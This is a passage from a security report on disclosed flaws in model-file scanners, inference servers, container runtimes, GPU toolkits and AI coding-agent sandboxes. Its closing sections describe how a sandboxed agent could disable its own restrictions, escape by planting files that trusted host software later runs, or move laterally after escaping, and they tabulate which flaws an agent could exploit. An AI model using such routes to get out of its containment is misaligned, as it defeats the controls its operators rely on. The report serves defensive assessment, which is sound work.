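PickleBall blocked all 84 files, but it might not block every attack. An attacker could still try to misuse the functions it allows, and Kellas and colleagues say only that PickleBall makes attacks harder.

### Tests of scanners

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it and warns the user if the file looks dangerous. If the scanner misses a malicious file, the code runs with full rights when the user loads it. A restricted loader blocks any function it doesn't recognise, but a scanner has the advantage that users can still open unusual models after checking a warning.

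Most scanners classify a file by the functions it names. ModelScan mainly looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, Fickling flags any function that isn't on a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. But the same function can be part of an attack in one file and of ordinary loading in another, so Qin and colleagues built DITTO to take account of how a file uses each function. It traces the pickle program without executing the risky steps, extracts the parts that matter for security and passes them to a language model, which classifies the file as malicious or not.

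The comparison of DITTO with the other three scanners used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The table's rates for false alarms and missed malicious files cover only files that the scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files it could process | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
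| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The older scanners' miss rates exclude files they could not process, which makes the scanners look better than they were. Seven of the malicious samples came from earlier research on evading scanners, and none of the three older tools could process any of them. PickleScan's 0% miss rate therefore covers only the malicious files it could read, and at least seven others got no verdict. An operator can reject every file without a verdict, but with ModelScan this would mean rejecting about a fifth of all files.

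Kellas and colleagues also showed that attackers can evade scanners. They made two malicious test models, and both passed two leading scanners. Some flaws exposed by such research are easy to fix, but a scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions can miss any that are not on the list.

DITTO's results depend on the language model that makes the decision. The figures in the table are averages over three runs with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO gave fewer false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues note that the missed files were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as one that only prints a message. With a small Gemini model from Google, DITTO classified every file correctly. Changing the language model would therefore mean repeating the whole test. A single model's output can also be inconsistent.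 In 7 of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the explanation described harmless behaviour but the verdict was still "likely malicious".

Nobody has compared DITTO and PickleBall under the same conditions. Their test sets overlap, and PickleBall refused about a fifth of the shared harmless files, while DITTO flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless files in its larger set. DITTO looks much more convenient on those figures, but its verdict takes about four seconds and may be wrong. PickleBall enforces its list even against attacks nobody has recognised. A developer could use both by scanning files first and opening those that pass with a restricted loader.

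### When malicious files are rare

Suppose a developer scans 100,000 model files, of which 100 are malicious. The scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) It catches 95 malicious files and misses five, and it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless files. Of the 1,094 flagged files, 95, or 8.7%, are malicious.

So fewer than one alarm in ten points to a malicious file, even though the scanner sounds accurate. At 15 minutes each, investigating all the alarms would take about 274 hours. People who keep finding nothing tend to start approving files without looking closely, which makes the 95 real alarms less useful.

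The false alarm rate matters far more here than the catch rate. At its rates from the test, DITTO would flag all 100 malicious files and about 700 harmless ones, so one alarm in eight would be real. At PickleScan's rates, about one alarm in 290 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, a scanner that catches 95% of malicious files could flag only about one harmless file in a thousand.

Test sets understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, because they contain so many malicious files. In the test of DITTO, nearly 9% of the files were malicious, and about 93% of DITTO's alarms were real. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the recent pickle files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them all and found them harmless. A further 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, had the milder label "caution", which gives users little guidance. Attackers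 do upload malicious models to Hugging Face, but malicious files seem to be rare enough among popular recent ones that most alarms are false.

When attacks are rare, a restricted loader also refuses more harmless files than malicious ones. But a refused file runs no code, and nobody has to investigate the refusal unless they need that model.

### Gaps in the disclosures and the tests

Software makers influence which flaws are publicly recognised as flaws. In October 2025, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, reported a flaw in a Transformers tool for converting model files. The vendor rejected the report in November, and Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed the flaw in December, still without a fix. The PyTorch team also rejected Cherny's report,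 calling it out of scope. Such rejections leave users without a patch, though a maker can reasonably argue that nobody should open files from strangers. A library may have many CVEs only because its maintainers accept more reports.

The disclosures also give little information about actual attacks. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used the NeMo, Uni2TS or FlexTok flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in the official records for the first NeMo flaw and the PyTorch memory flaw, but it made those assessments two and three days after publication, too early to rule out much. Unit 42, Cato Networks and Pluto are, or are part of, companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to look for such flaws and to describe them dramatically. The fixes and the vendors' own records confirm that most of the flaws were real, but they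 don't show how likely anyone was to use them.

The two sets of tests used largely the same malicious files. By Qin and colleagues' description of their sources, 83 of their 92 malicious files came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues had used. Qin and colleagues also found that one of the 84 "malicious" files in that collection was harmless, so PickleBall's perfect score included one wrong refusal. The samples are also few. Even if a scanner caught 92 of 92 independent samples, its true miss rate could be about 3%. Nor do attackers choose their files at random, since they can run free scanners on their own files and upload only those that pass.

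Both studies tested only pickle files. The NeMo, Transformers and SGLang flaws involved settings, bundled code or templates, so a tool that reads only pickle programs would have missed them. In January 2026, Unit 42 noted that Hugging Face didn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. As publishers move away from pickle, the best-tested defences will cover a smaller share of the files that developers load.

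## Disclosed flaws in inference servers and media parsers

Inference servers accept input from strangers, so an attacker may be able to take one over without persuading anyone to load a malicious model. Researchers described four such cases in 2025 and 2026, involving vLLM, Nvidia's Triton, Ollama, and a group of servers that share copied code.

### A video decoder inside vLLM

CVE-2026-22778, the vLLM memory leak, is the clearest case of a transitive dependency giving attackers a path to the weights. An attacker can go from the leak to running code through FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also appear inside videos. According to Red Hat's *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support*, vLLM had replaced the decord library with OpenCV for video.

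Google published the decoder flaw in September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM advisory. MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) classifies it as a heap buffer overflow, in which a program overwrites neighbouring memory. Such flaws are hard to exploit alone, because operating systems place a program's data at random addresses and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. According to NVD, the vLLM leak reduces the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about eight.

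The decoder flaw looked fairly minor by itself. SUSE's *CVE-2025-9951* rates it 6.5, assuming no effect on confidentiality, and Google rated it 7.2 under a newer version of the scoring system. The combined attack inside vLLM is rated 9.8. An operator who ranked fixes by SUSE's score would have given the flaw a low priority, even on a server where the decoder runs in the same container as the weights.

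A flaw in vLLM's video processing could let an attacker run commands on the server and, in vLLM's standard container, read the weights. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack works only on servers that offer a model that accepts video. vLLM requires no login by default, and requiring an API key (a password for programs) didn't help, because an attacker could trigger the flaw before vLLM checked the key. The summary *vLLM RCE in Video Processing* credits a GitHub user called dan-sec-ops with reporting the flaw.

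Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, which covers the company's own products built on vLLM, offers no workaround for operators who can't install the fix.

Operators who never handle video would be safer without the decoder, but removing it has been difficult. rdwj (2026), in *[CI/Build] Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency*, pointed out that most vLLM users run text models and still had to install OpenCV. Some couldn't safely use any version, because older ones contained the critical flaw and version 4.13 crashed at startup on systems that enforce FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography. vLLM had briefly used another library, PyAV, as its default for video, but then made it optional because of its licence. A vLLM maintainer replied that the project therefore still needed OpenCV, and the proposal remained open in late May 2026.

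An inference server can be attacked through the code that fetches the image or video a user refers to, as well as through the decoder. vLLM had added checks on what it may fetch after three earlier advisories. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a later flaw in which the code for one family of models skipped those checks. A user could make the server contact addresses the user chose or open files on its own disk, and replacing FFmpeg with a perfectly safe decoder would not have prevented this.

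According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, vLLM's API key check also depended on outside software. It relied on Starlette, a web library that trusted information from the web server beneath it. An attacker could use vLLM without the key in every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. GitHub submitted this entry on 22 June 2026, so an operator who had installed the video fix in February and set a key could still have had a server that was usable without the key four months later. Red Hat's list of affected products includes its Ansible automation platform and a tool for analysing vulnerabilities, neither of which is an inference server.

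### One mistake copied between servers

The processes of an inference server exchange data, often between machines. Several projects sent this data through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and deserialized it with pickle. The connections had no authentication, so anyone who could send a message to one could run code on the receiving machine. This is unsafe deserialization, the same class of flaw that malicious pickle files exploit, but here the data arrives over the network and no operator has to open a file.

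Researchers at the security company Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* describes how they then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and the same weakness in Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. The similarity came from code reuse. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects.

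A flaw in copied code is harder to fix than one in a shared dependency. If all six projects had used one faulty library, its maintainers could have fixed the flaw once and the projects could have updated. With copied code, someone has to find and fix the flaw in each project separately. A server's dependency list doesn't show the copied file, because that file is part of the server's own code.

The fixes also differed in strength. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, and Modular switched to another data-only format. Nvidia instead made TensorRT-LLM check that each message came from a holder of a secret key, which protects the server only as long as the key stays secret. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, it described SGLang's fixes as incomplete and Sarathi-Serve as still vulnerable.

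Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because a new version of vLLM's engine had replaced the old one. But according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, so the flaw remained for anyone still using it. The maintainers advised those users to keep the old engine on a secure network.

The vLLM flaw affects only deployments that split a model across several machines, in which the secondary machines receive data from a primary one. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives it a severity of 8.0, assuming an attacker who is already on a neighbouring network and has some access rights. Someone who had taken over the primary machine could use the flaw to take over the others. vLLM's maintainers don't expect this arrangement to be common. But operators mainly split models that are too large for one machine,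 so the vulnerable deployments may include some with unusually valuable weights.

Severity scores for the same basic mistake vary. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports both 6.3 and 9.3 for the original flaw in Meta's software, and Oligo cites 9.3 for the one in Nvidia's.

### Three flaws combined in Nvidia's Triton

Triton is an open-source inference server that runs models from many frameworks, using a separate component, called a backend, for each. In *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the cloud security company Wiz says it focused on the Python backend because it is popular and several other backends rely on it. A model that officially runs on another backend may therefore still use the Python backend's faulty code.

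The attack combined three flaws. One caused an error message to reveal a private internal name. With that name, an attacker could misuse a feature that lets clients share memory with the server, because Triton didn't check whether the client was allowed to use the memory it asked for. The attacker could then read and change the backend's internal data. Wiz described in general terms how this could lead to full control of the server but withheld the details of the last step. The attacker only needed to be able to send requests to Triton, without a login or a malicious model.

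None of the three Triton flaws was rated critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from the Spanish government's cybersecurity institute, gives the most serious one 8.1. The error-message leak scores 7.5, and SecurityWeek reports a medium rating for the third. The vLLM flaw's 9.8 isn't directly comparable, because it covers a whole attack and each Triton score covers only one part of one.

Wiz lists model theft first among the possible outcomes, ahead of stolen user data, manipulated answers and attacks on other systems in the network. Theft is plausible because the Python backend includes a process that loads and runs models. But Wiz inferred that someone who controls the server could steal a model, and doesn't describe copying one. An attacker would also need access to the complete weights and a way to move them out, and a limit on outgoing data could block that transfer.

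Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia acknowledged the report the next day. Both companies disclosed the flaws on 4 August, 81 days after the report, and Nvidia released the fix the same day. Users had to update both Triton and the Python backend to version 25.07.

### Ollama's memory leak

Ollama is an open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. On 5 May 2026, the data security company Cyera disclosed CVE-2026-7482, an out-of-bounds read flaw in how Ollama loads GGUF model files. Ollama used the sizes stated in a file without checking them, so a malicious file could make it read past the end of the file's data into other parts of its memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.1.

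This case requires a malicious model file, but the attacker can supply it. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes an attack over the network that needs no login. In the SGLang template flaw, by contrast, the operator had to load a malicious model first.

The Ollama flaw leaks data but doesn't let the attacker run code. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which reproduces Cyera's research, lists users' messages, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and environment variables among the contents of the leaked memory. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and API keys. Cyera's list doesn't include weights, but a leaked key could expose them if it gave access to where they are stored.

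The fix had been available in version 0.17.1 since 25 February, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). People who update routinely therefore had 69 days to install it before Cyera's disclosure.

### What the attacker needed in each case

| Case | What the attacker sends | Malicious model file? | Protection by login | Possible result | Severity score | Fix |
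|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM video decoder | A request with a video | No | None by default; API key ineffective | Runs code | 9.8 | 0.14.1 |
| Copied deserialization code | A message to an internal connection | No | None on the connection | Runs code | 6.3 to 9.3 | Separate in each project |
| Triton | Requests to the server | No | None needed | Runs code | 8.1 for the worst flaw | 25.07 |
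| Ollama | A model file | Yes, supplied by the attacker | None needed | Leaks memory | 9.1 | 0.17.1 |

All four attacks were possible without a login in at least some setups, so a working login in front of the server would have stopped many of them. It would help much less against a paying customer, because a company that sells access to a model has to accept customers' requests and, if the model takes video, decode their videos.

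### Frontier developers and hosts of open models

Outsiders know little about the software that frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) use to run their models. Oligo's list of SGLang adopters, taken from the project's own page, includes xAI, but that doesn't mean xAI uses SGLang for its main models. Any estimate of how each flaw would affect a frontier developer therefore depends on assumptions about its systems.

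The decoder flaw is the most worrying of the four for a developer with private servers. A firewall can keep strangers from contacting an inference server directly, but the developer's public product still passes strangers' images and videos to it. Unless the developer decodes media in a separate container, one malicious file could be enough to let an attacker run code alongside the weights.

The copied deserialization code is mostly useful to an attacker who is already inside the network. Outsiders can't reach the connections between server processes on a private network, but someone who has taken over one machine could use the flaw to move to others. That attacker might have entered through a decoder, or might be an AI agent that has escaped its sandbox. If the developer trusts its internal network, no other barrier would stop the attacker at this point.

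Triton's flaws would threaten a frontier developer only if the attacker could use Triton's own interface, including its memory-sharing feature. A gateway that passes on only customers' prompts would probably block the attack from outside, but not from the internal network. Ollama is an unlikely choice for serving a frontier model to millions of people, but an employee might run it on a test machine, where the main danger would be leaked keys.

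An organisation that hosts open models has less reason to worry about theft of the weights, because anyone can download them. But it may be more directly exposed to attack, since its customers often choose which models to run and may have access to more of the server's functions. An attacker could read other customers' prompts, take their privately adapted models, change the answers they receive or use the GPUs. The Ohio Supercomputer Center, which runs computers for researchers, announced that it had deprecated all vLLM versions before 0.14.1 in response to the vLLM flaw, and advised its clients to use newer ones.

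### What counts of exposed servers measure

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. Two days after the disclosure, ThaiCERT wrote in a headline that the flaw might expose "over" 300,000 servers. But Cyera's estimate covers all reachable servers, and some of them must already have had Ollama's fix, which had been out for ten weeks by then.

Reachable servers also differ in what an attacker could gain from them. Some may be duplicates under different addresses, or decoys that researchers run to observe attacks. Many contain only a public model and the server owner's experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the 300,000 are duplicates or decoys, that 60% of the rest lack the fix, and that 2% of those hold a private model. That leaves 2,880 servers, or about 1% of the 300,000. Even on those, the flaw might leak passwords rather than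 the model.

Oligo reported thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It identified them by the greeting ZeroMQ sends, which is the same whatever program uses it. ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, so the count includes programs unrelated to AI and programs that never use pickle. Oligo says some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers but does not say how many.

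The larger problem for frontier weights is that these counts leave out private servers, so a fall in the Ollama count wouldn't necessarily mean that frontier models are safer. An internet scan doesn't detect a server behind a company's gateway, even though the gateway may pass strangers' videos to the server's decoder.

### From disclosure to first attack

Nobody seems to have published the date of a first attack for any of the four cases, so the time from disclosure to exploitation is unknown. The closest thing to a primary observation is a field in official CVE records where CISA notes whether it knows of exploitation. Its values are "none", "poc" (someone has published a proof of concept that demonstrates the attack) and "active".

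CISA entered "none" as the exploitation status of the vLLM deserialization flaw 29 minutes after publication. It entered "none" for CVE-2026-22778 the day after publication and noted that attackers could automate the attack. For the FFmpeg decoder flaw, it entered "poc" on 10 September 2025, a day after Google last changed the entry. As with the model-file flaws, CISA made these entries too early to show whether attacks followed.

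An attacker could have had an advantage for almost five months, the time between the first demonstration of the decoder flaw and vLLM's advisory warning operators that it affected them. Anyone who knew that vLLM used OpenCV for video could have worked out that vLLM was affected, though they would still have had to find the memory leak or get around the random addresses another way. Some users then waited much longer for the fix. On 29 June 2026, 147 days after the vLLM advisory, Red Hat was still adding fix notices to the NVD entry, which by then listed version 3.3 of its inference server as affected.

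Nvidia's fix for Triton and Wiz's account of the attack appeared on the same day, so users had no time to update before the attack was public. Ollama's users had ten weeks, but attackers could study the public fix during that time. The date of the advisory may therefore be a poor starting point for measuring how fast attackers react.

### Possible attacks and actual thefts

No public case shows an attacker taking a frontier model's weights through a flaw in an inference server or media parser. Oligo mentions one campaign against AI infrastructure, called ShadowRay, in which attackers installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's GPUs. Mining is an easier way to make money than selling a stolen model, and it doesn't require moving hundreds of gigabytes out of a network. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many state attacks never become public,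 as RAND's experts noted.

Disclosures also depend heavily on where researchers look. Wiz picked Triton's Python backend for its popularity and found three flaws. The next month, Nvidia disclosed another flaw in the same backend, which could also let an attacker run code, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025). Hacking contests also direct researchers' attention. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes Triton's error-message leak as an entry from Pwn2Own, which pays for working attacks on chosen products. The backend may be unusually weak, or unusually many people may have examined it.

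Software that outsiders can't examine gets almost no disclosures of this kind. A frontier developer that wrote its own inference server may have avoided the copied ZeroMQ code, or it may have made the same mistake in its private code, and public records don't show which. The records are incomplete even for open projects. Oligo reported that some known flaws, such as the one in Sarathi-Serve, had no CVE.

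The number of CVEs does not match the number of ways into a server. The single mistake that Oligo traced produced at least four CVEs in different projects, while one attack on Triton required combining three CVEs and the one on vLLM required two. These disclosures show that a request or a video could have given an outsider control of a widely used inference server. Researchers would need operators' records of attacks to estimate how often that happens.

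## Disclosed flaws in container runtimes, images and code sandboxes

An attacker who takes over an inference server is usually still inside a container, and an agent with a command shell often runs in one too. To reach the host machine and whatever else runs on it, either must get past the software that creates and isolates containers.

### Four layers between a container and its host

The kernel gives each container a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, processes and network connections. It also limits the container's memory and filters its system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. If an attacker can exploit a kernel flaw through calls that the filter allows, the other restrictions don't help, because the same kernel enforces them.

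To create a container, the runtime asks the kernel to set up this view and then starts the first process inside it. The runtime usually has administrative rights on the host while it does this, and the files and settings it handles may come from an untrusted image. A flaw at this stage can give a container access to the host as soon as it starts.

An attacker who controls the orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, can start a container with more rights. Kubernetes runs a management program, the kubelet, on every machine. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, warns in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker who escapes a container might gain access to the kubelet. That would give them control of the other containers on the machine and possibly a way into the whole cluster.

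An ordinary container can't use the host's GPUs, so containers that run models on them need another layer of software. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives a container access to the GPUs as it starts. Parts of the toolkit run with administrative rights on the host, so a flaw in them can expose the host even if the kernel and the runtime work correctly.

Surveys cited by Marchand and colleagues list more than 200 weaknesses across container software. In *Bulkhead*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the recent ones to software that fails to distinguish file paths that lead to the container from those that lead to the host. They say these flaws have become more common as cloud systems share GPUs and agents' working folders with containers.

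### Kernel flaws that reach the host

On 22 September 2026, the security firm DepthFirst published research on CVE-2026-80521, a kernel flaw that lets code in a container gain root on the host. The faulty code handles communication between processes on the same machine, which Docker and Kubernetes allow by default, so an attacker only needs to run code in a container. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes the flaw as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, and gives its severity as 7.8.

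The kernel's developers fixed the flaw on 6 August. On 23 September, 48 days later, Ubuntu still hadn't delivered the fix to any of its affected releases, although DepthFirst had published working attack code for one of them. Neither Ubuntu nor DepthFirst offered a temporary workaround. Operators could apply the kernel developers' patch themselves or, as DepthFirst recommends, move untrusted work to microVMs. There were no confirmed reports of attacks.

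DepthFirst found the flaw using its own AI model and a human-operated testing system, and a researcher at OpenAI reported it independently. DepthFirst concludes that organisations should stop treating containers as a security boundary. The company builds AI for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but kernel flaws disclosed in April and July 2026 also let attackers gain root on the host. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* describes a test of one 2026 kernel flaw, CVE-2026-31431, on Red Hat's own container platform. The tester found that the flaw was exploitable and that default controls probably wouldn't stop it.

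Virtual machines also partly depend on the host's kernel. In October 2026, a kernel flaw let a virtual machine read host memory in the hosting company Vercel's live sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

### Three flaws in runC

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes use runC as their default runtime on Linux. On 5 November 2025, its maintainers disclosed three flaws: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. Normally, runC stops a container from writing to special files that control the host's kernel. Each flaw could let a malicious container setup bypass this protection and allow a full breakout.

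The attacker has to influence how the container is set up, for instance by supplying the image or its build instructions. According to the maintainers' advisory, *runc container breakouts* (Sarai, 2025), the attacks are impossible if operators don't run images from unknown or unverified sources. Sarai scores each flaw at 7.3 but cautions that this score is for runC itself. The score would probably be much higher for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes.

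One of the flaws was a stronger version of a problem from 2019. The maintainers had known that such an attack was possible and had discussed it publicly at conferences, but the flaw was reported before they had finished a more thorough fix. The runtimes youki, crun and LXC apparently had similar flaws. LXC's developers don't count them as security issues, even though the same weakness can be a high-severity CVE in another project, because they consider this type of container insecure anyway.

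The fixes, more than 20 patches, are in runC versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Software vendors who received an early version found that some containers failed to start on busy systems, and Sarai put the worst-case failure rate at about 3%. The public release corrected this. Ubuntu's update then caused other problems, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) fixed on 24 November. Such problems give operators a reason to test updates before installing them, which leaves their systems vulnerable for longer.

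CNCF also recommends not running containers as root. The main vLLM image runs as root by default, so a standard deployment lacks this protection unless the operator changes the account it runs under.

### A GPU toolkit that many customers share

Wiz found CVE-2025-23266 in Nvidia's Container Toolkit and reported it through the Pwn2Own contest on 17 May 2025. The toolkit runs helper programs on the host while a container starts. One of these programs accepted settings from the container's image, so whoever built the image could run code as root on the host. Nvidia disclosed the flaw 59 days later, with a severity score of 9.0.

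Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* says the flaw is most dangerous in cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. To exploit it, an attacker needs to get an image of their choice onto the host, and these services let any paying customer do that. With root on the host, the attacker could read or change the data and models of every other customer on that machine.

Only the cloud provider can update the toolkit, so the other customers can do little about this, even if they have patched their inference servers and decoders, loaded only safetensors files and required a login. A developer that rents whole machines is much less exposed than one that rents a single GPU on a machine shared with other customers.

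In earlier demonstrations, Wiz researchers used similar container escapes to access sensitive customer data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. The CVE record for the toolkit flaw (GCVE, 2025) lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made that assessment less than nine hours after publication. Nvidia's description in the record mentions only a vulnerability in "some hooks used to initialize the container" and possible effects such as data tampering. An operator would need Wiz's account to learn that the attack comes from the image, and that keeping a machine off the internet therefore doesn't protect it.

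Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 are vulnerable, and 1.17.8 has the fix. Operators who couldn't update could turn off the faulty feature. The year before, Wiz had disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a similar flaw in the toolkit that also allowed host takeover. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a later flaw in versions up to 1.19.0, a race condition that lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards. Wiz advises providers to assume that containers will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, between customers.

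Code can also escape a container through an inference server. In April 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Model Runner, its tool for running models. Both let code in a container run code on the host, and both were in inference backends, the components that run the model.

### Sandboxes for code that AI writes

Docker Sandboxes, a product for confining coding agents, runs each agent in its own small virtual machine and shares the project's folder with it. On Macs, a flaw in the host's file-sharing service let malicious code inside the virtual machine read and change files elsewhere on the host, with the rights of the account running the virtual machine. The escape didn't require a flaw in the hypervisor. Docker's documentation had described a protection against this kind of escape since March 2026.

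The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes CVE-2026-77179, a flaw with a score of 9.4. A second flaw, with a score of 8.7, let a sandbox connect to host services it shouldn't have been able to reach. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0 on 7 September 2026 and has reported no exploitation.

On 25 August 2026, Nvidia published fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in its agent sandbox OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw. Two of the OpenShell vulnerabilities have a severity score of 9.9, and one of those two is a sandbox escape, according to the Japanese news site Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

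DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, runs a coding agent and restricts what it may do. Other software on the same machine can control the agent through a local interface. This interface used information in each request to decide whether to trust it, and didn't check where the request came from. A sandboxed agent could therefore turn off its own restrictions. OX Security, which found the flaw, reports in *CVE-2026-82533* that this worked with the default settings and without a password or key.

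VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass* rates the flaw 9.4 and notes that it also exposed all stored conversations. Version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixes the flaw. Stronger kernel isolation wouldn't have helped, because the agent could contact the program that set its permissions.

Researchers at Pillar Security found a broader version of this problem in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) explain in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that an agent could usually escape by writing something that trusted software outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

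### When nobody maintains the boundary

Terrarium is an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere for running Python code written by users or language models. It runs the code inside a JavaScript program, and CVE-2026-5752 let the confined code reach that program's functions and then run commands as root in the surrounding container. According to CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), an attacker could then read environment variables and contact databases on the container's network, among other things. The attacker would normally need another weakness to get from the container to the host.

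CERT/CC notified Cohere on 19 February 2026 and published the flaw 61 days later, on 21 April. Early coverage, such as Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape*, reported that nobody actively maintained the project and that CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate a patch. By 24 April, CERT/CC had updated its notice to say that Cohere had released a fix, version 1.0.1. Cohere has archived the project and won't release any more patches.

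Installing 1.0.1 protects users against this flaw, but they will get no fix for the next one. An operator can run an abandoned image decoder in a container that has no access to the weights. If the sandbox itself is abandoned, the operator has to replace it or put another barrier around it, and may not notice the need because the software still works.

Vulnerability databases are little help in noticing that a project has been abandoned. They list known flaws, and an abandoned project may have few entries because nobody is looking for flaws in it or answering reports. Copied code is also a problem, as it was with the ZeroMQ code in inference servers. According to Claw Times, GitHub users had made 56 copies of Terrarium's code.

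Terrarium had 312 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, so it probably had few users. Cohere may still maintain a version for its own customers, since Releasebot's *Cohere Release Notes* mentions a security update to a Terrarium image in the company's commercial platform.

### Which of these flaws an agent could use

| Flaw | Component | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains | Severity score | Fixed in |
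|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-80521 | Linux kernel | Code in a container | Root on the host | 7.8 | 7.1.10 and 7.2 |
| Three runC flaws | Runtime | The container's setup | Control of the host | 7.3 each | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Nvidia Container Toolkit | The container's image | Root on the host | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-77179 | Docker Sandboxes on Macs | Code in the virtual machine | Access to host files | 9.4 | 0.42.0 |
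| CVE-2026-82533 | DeepSeek Harness | Code in the sandbox | Control of the agent's permissions | 9.4 | 0.1.2-alpha.1 |
| CVE-2026-5752 | Terrarium | Code in the sandbox | Root in the surrounding container | 9.3 | 1.0.1 |

An agent that can run commands already meets the condition for exploiting the kernel flaw and the flaws in the three sandbox products. It usually can't exploit the runC and toolkit flaws, because it can't choose its own image or decide how its container starts, unless its task includes building or starting containers, as some software development does. Customers of a shared GPU service choose their own images, so the toolkit flaw is much more useful to them than to a typical agent.

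Terrarium's flaw has a higher score than the kernel flaw, even though it gives an attacker root access only inside a container, while the kernel flaw gives root access on the host.

### Old flaws in container images

Developers usually build a container image by adding their own software to a base image, such as a version of Ubuntu with GPU libraries. The new image inherits everything in the base image, including packages the application never uses. These packages normally stay at the same version until someone rebuilds the image. An image with no known flaws when it was built can therefore have dozens a year later, as researchers find flaws in its packages.

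To count the disclosed flaws in an image, a scanner lists the image's packages and their versions and looks each one up in vulnerability databases. It counts the matches, many of which may be impossible to exploit because the faulty package never runs or the application never calls the faulty function. Linux distributors often fix a flaw without moving to the original project's new version, so a scanner that compares only version numbers can report a flaw that has already been fixed.

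The databases also contain mistakes. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026), a record from Luxembourg's computer security centre, includes data that lists Terrarium 1.0.1 as affected, although CERT/CC describes that version as the fix. A scanner that relied on this data would flag a patched system as vulnerable, and its owner might conclude that no fix existed.

The same record includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which predicts the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Despite the severity of Terrarium's flaw, its estimate on 30 September 2026 was 0.22%, higher than the estimates for only about 11% of scored vulnerabilities. Terrarium is an unlikely target because it has so few users. But EPSS doesn't account for a particular operator's setup, and an operator who lets strangers run code in an unpatched Terrarium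 sandbox has a serious problem.

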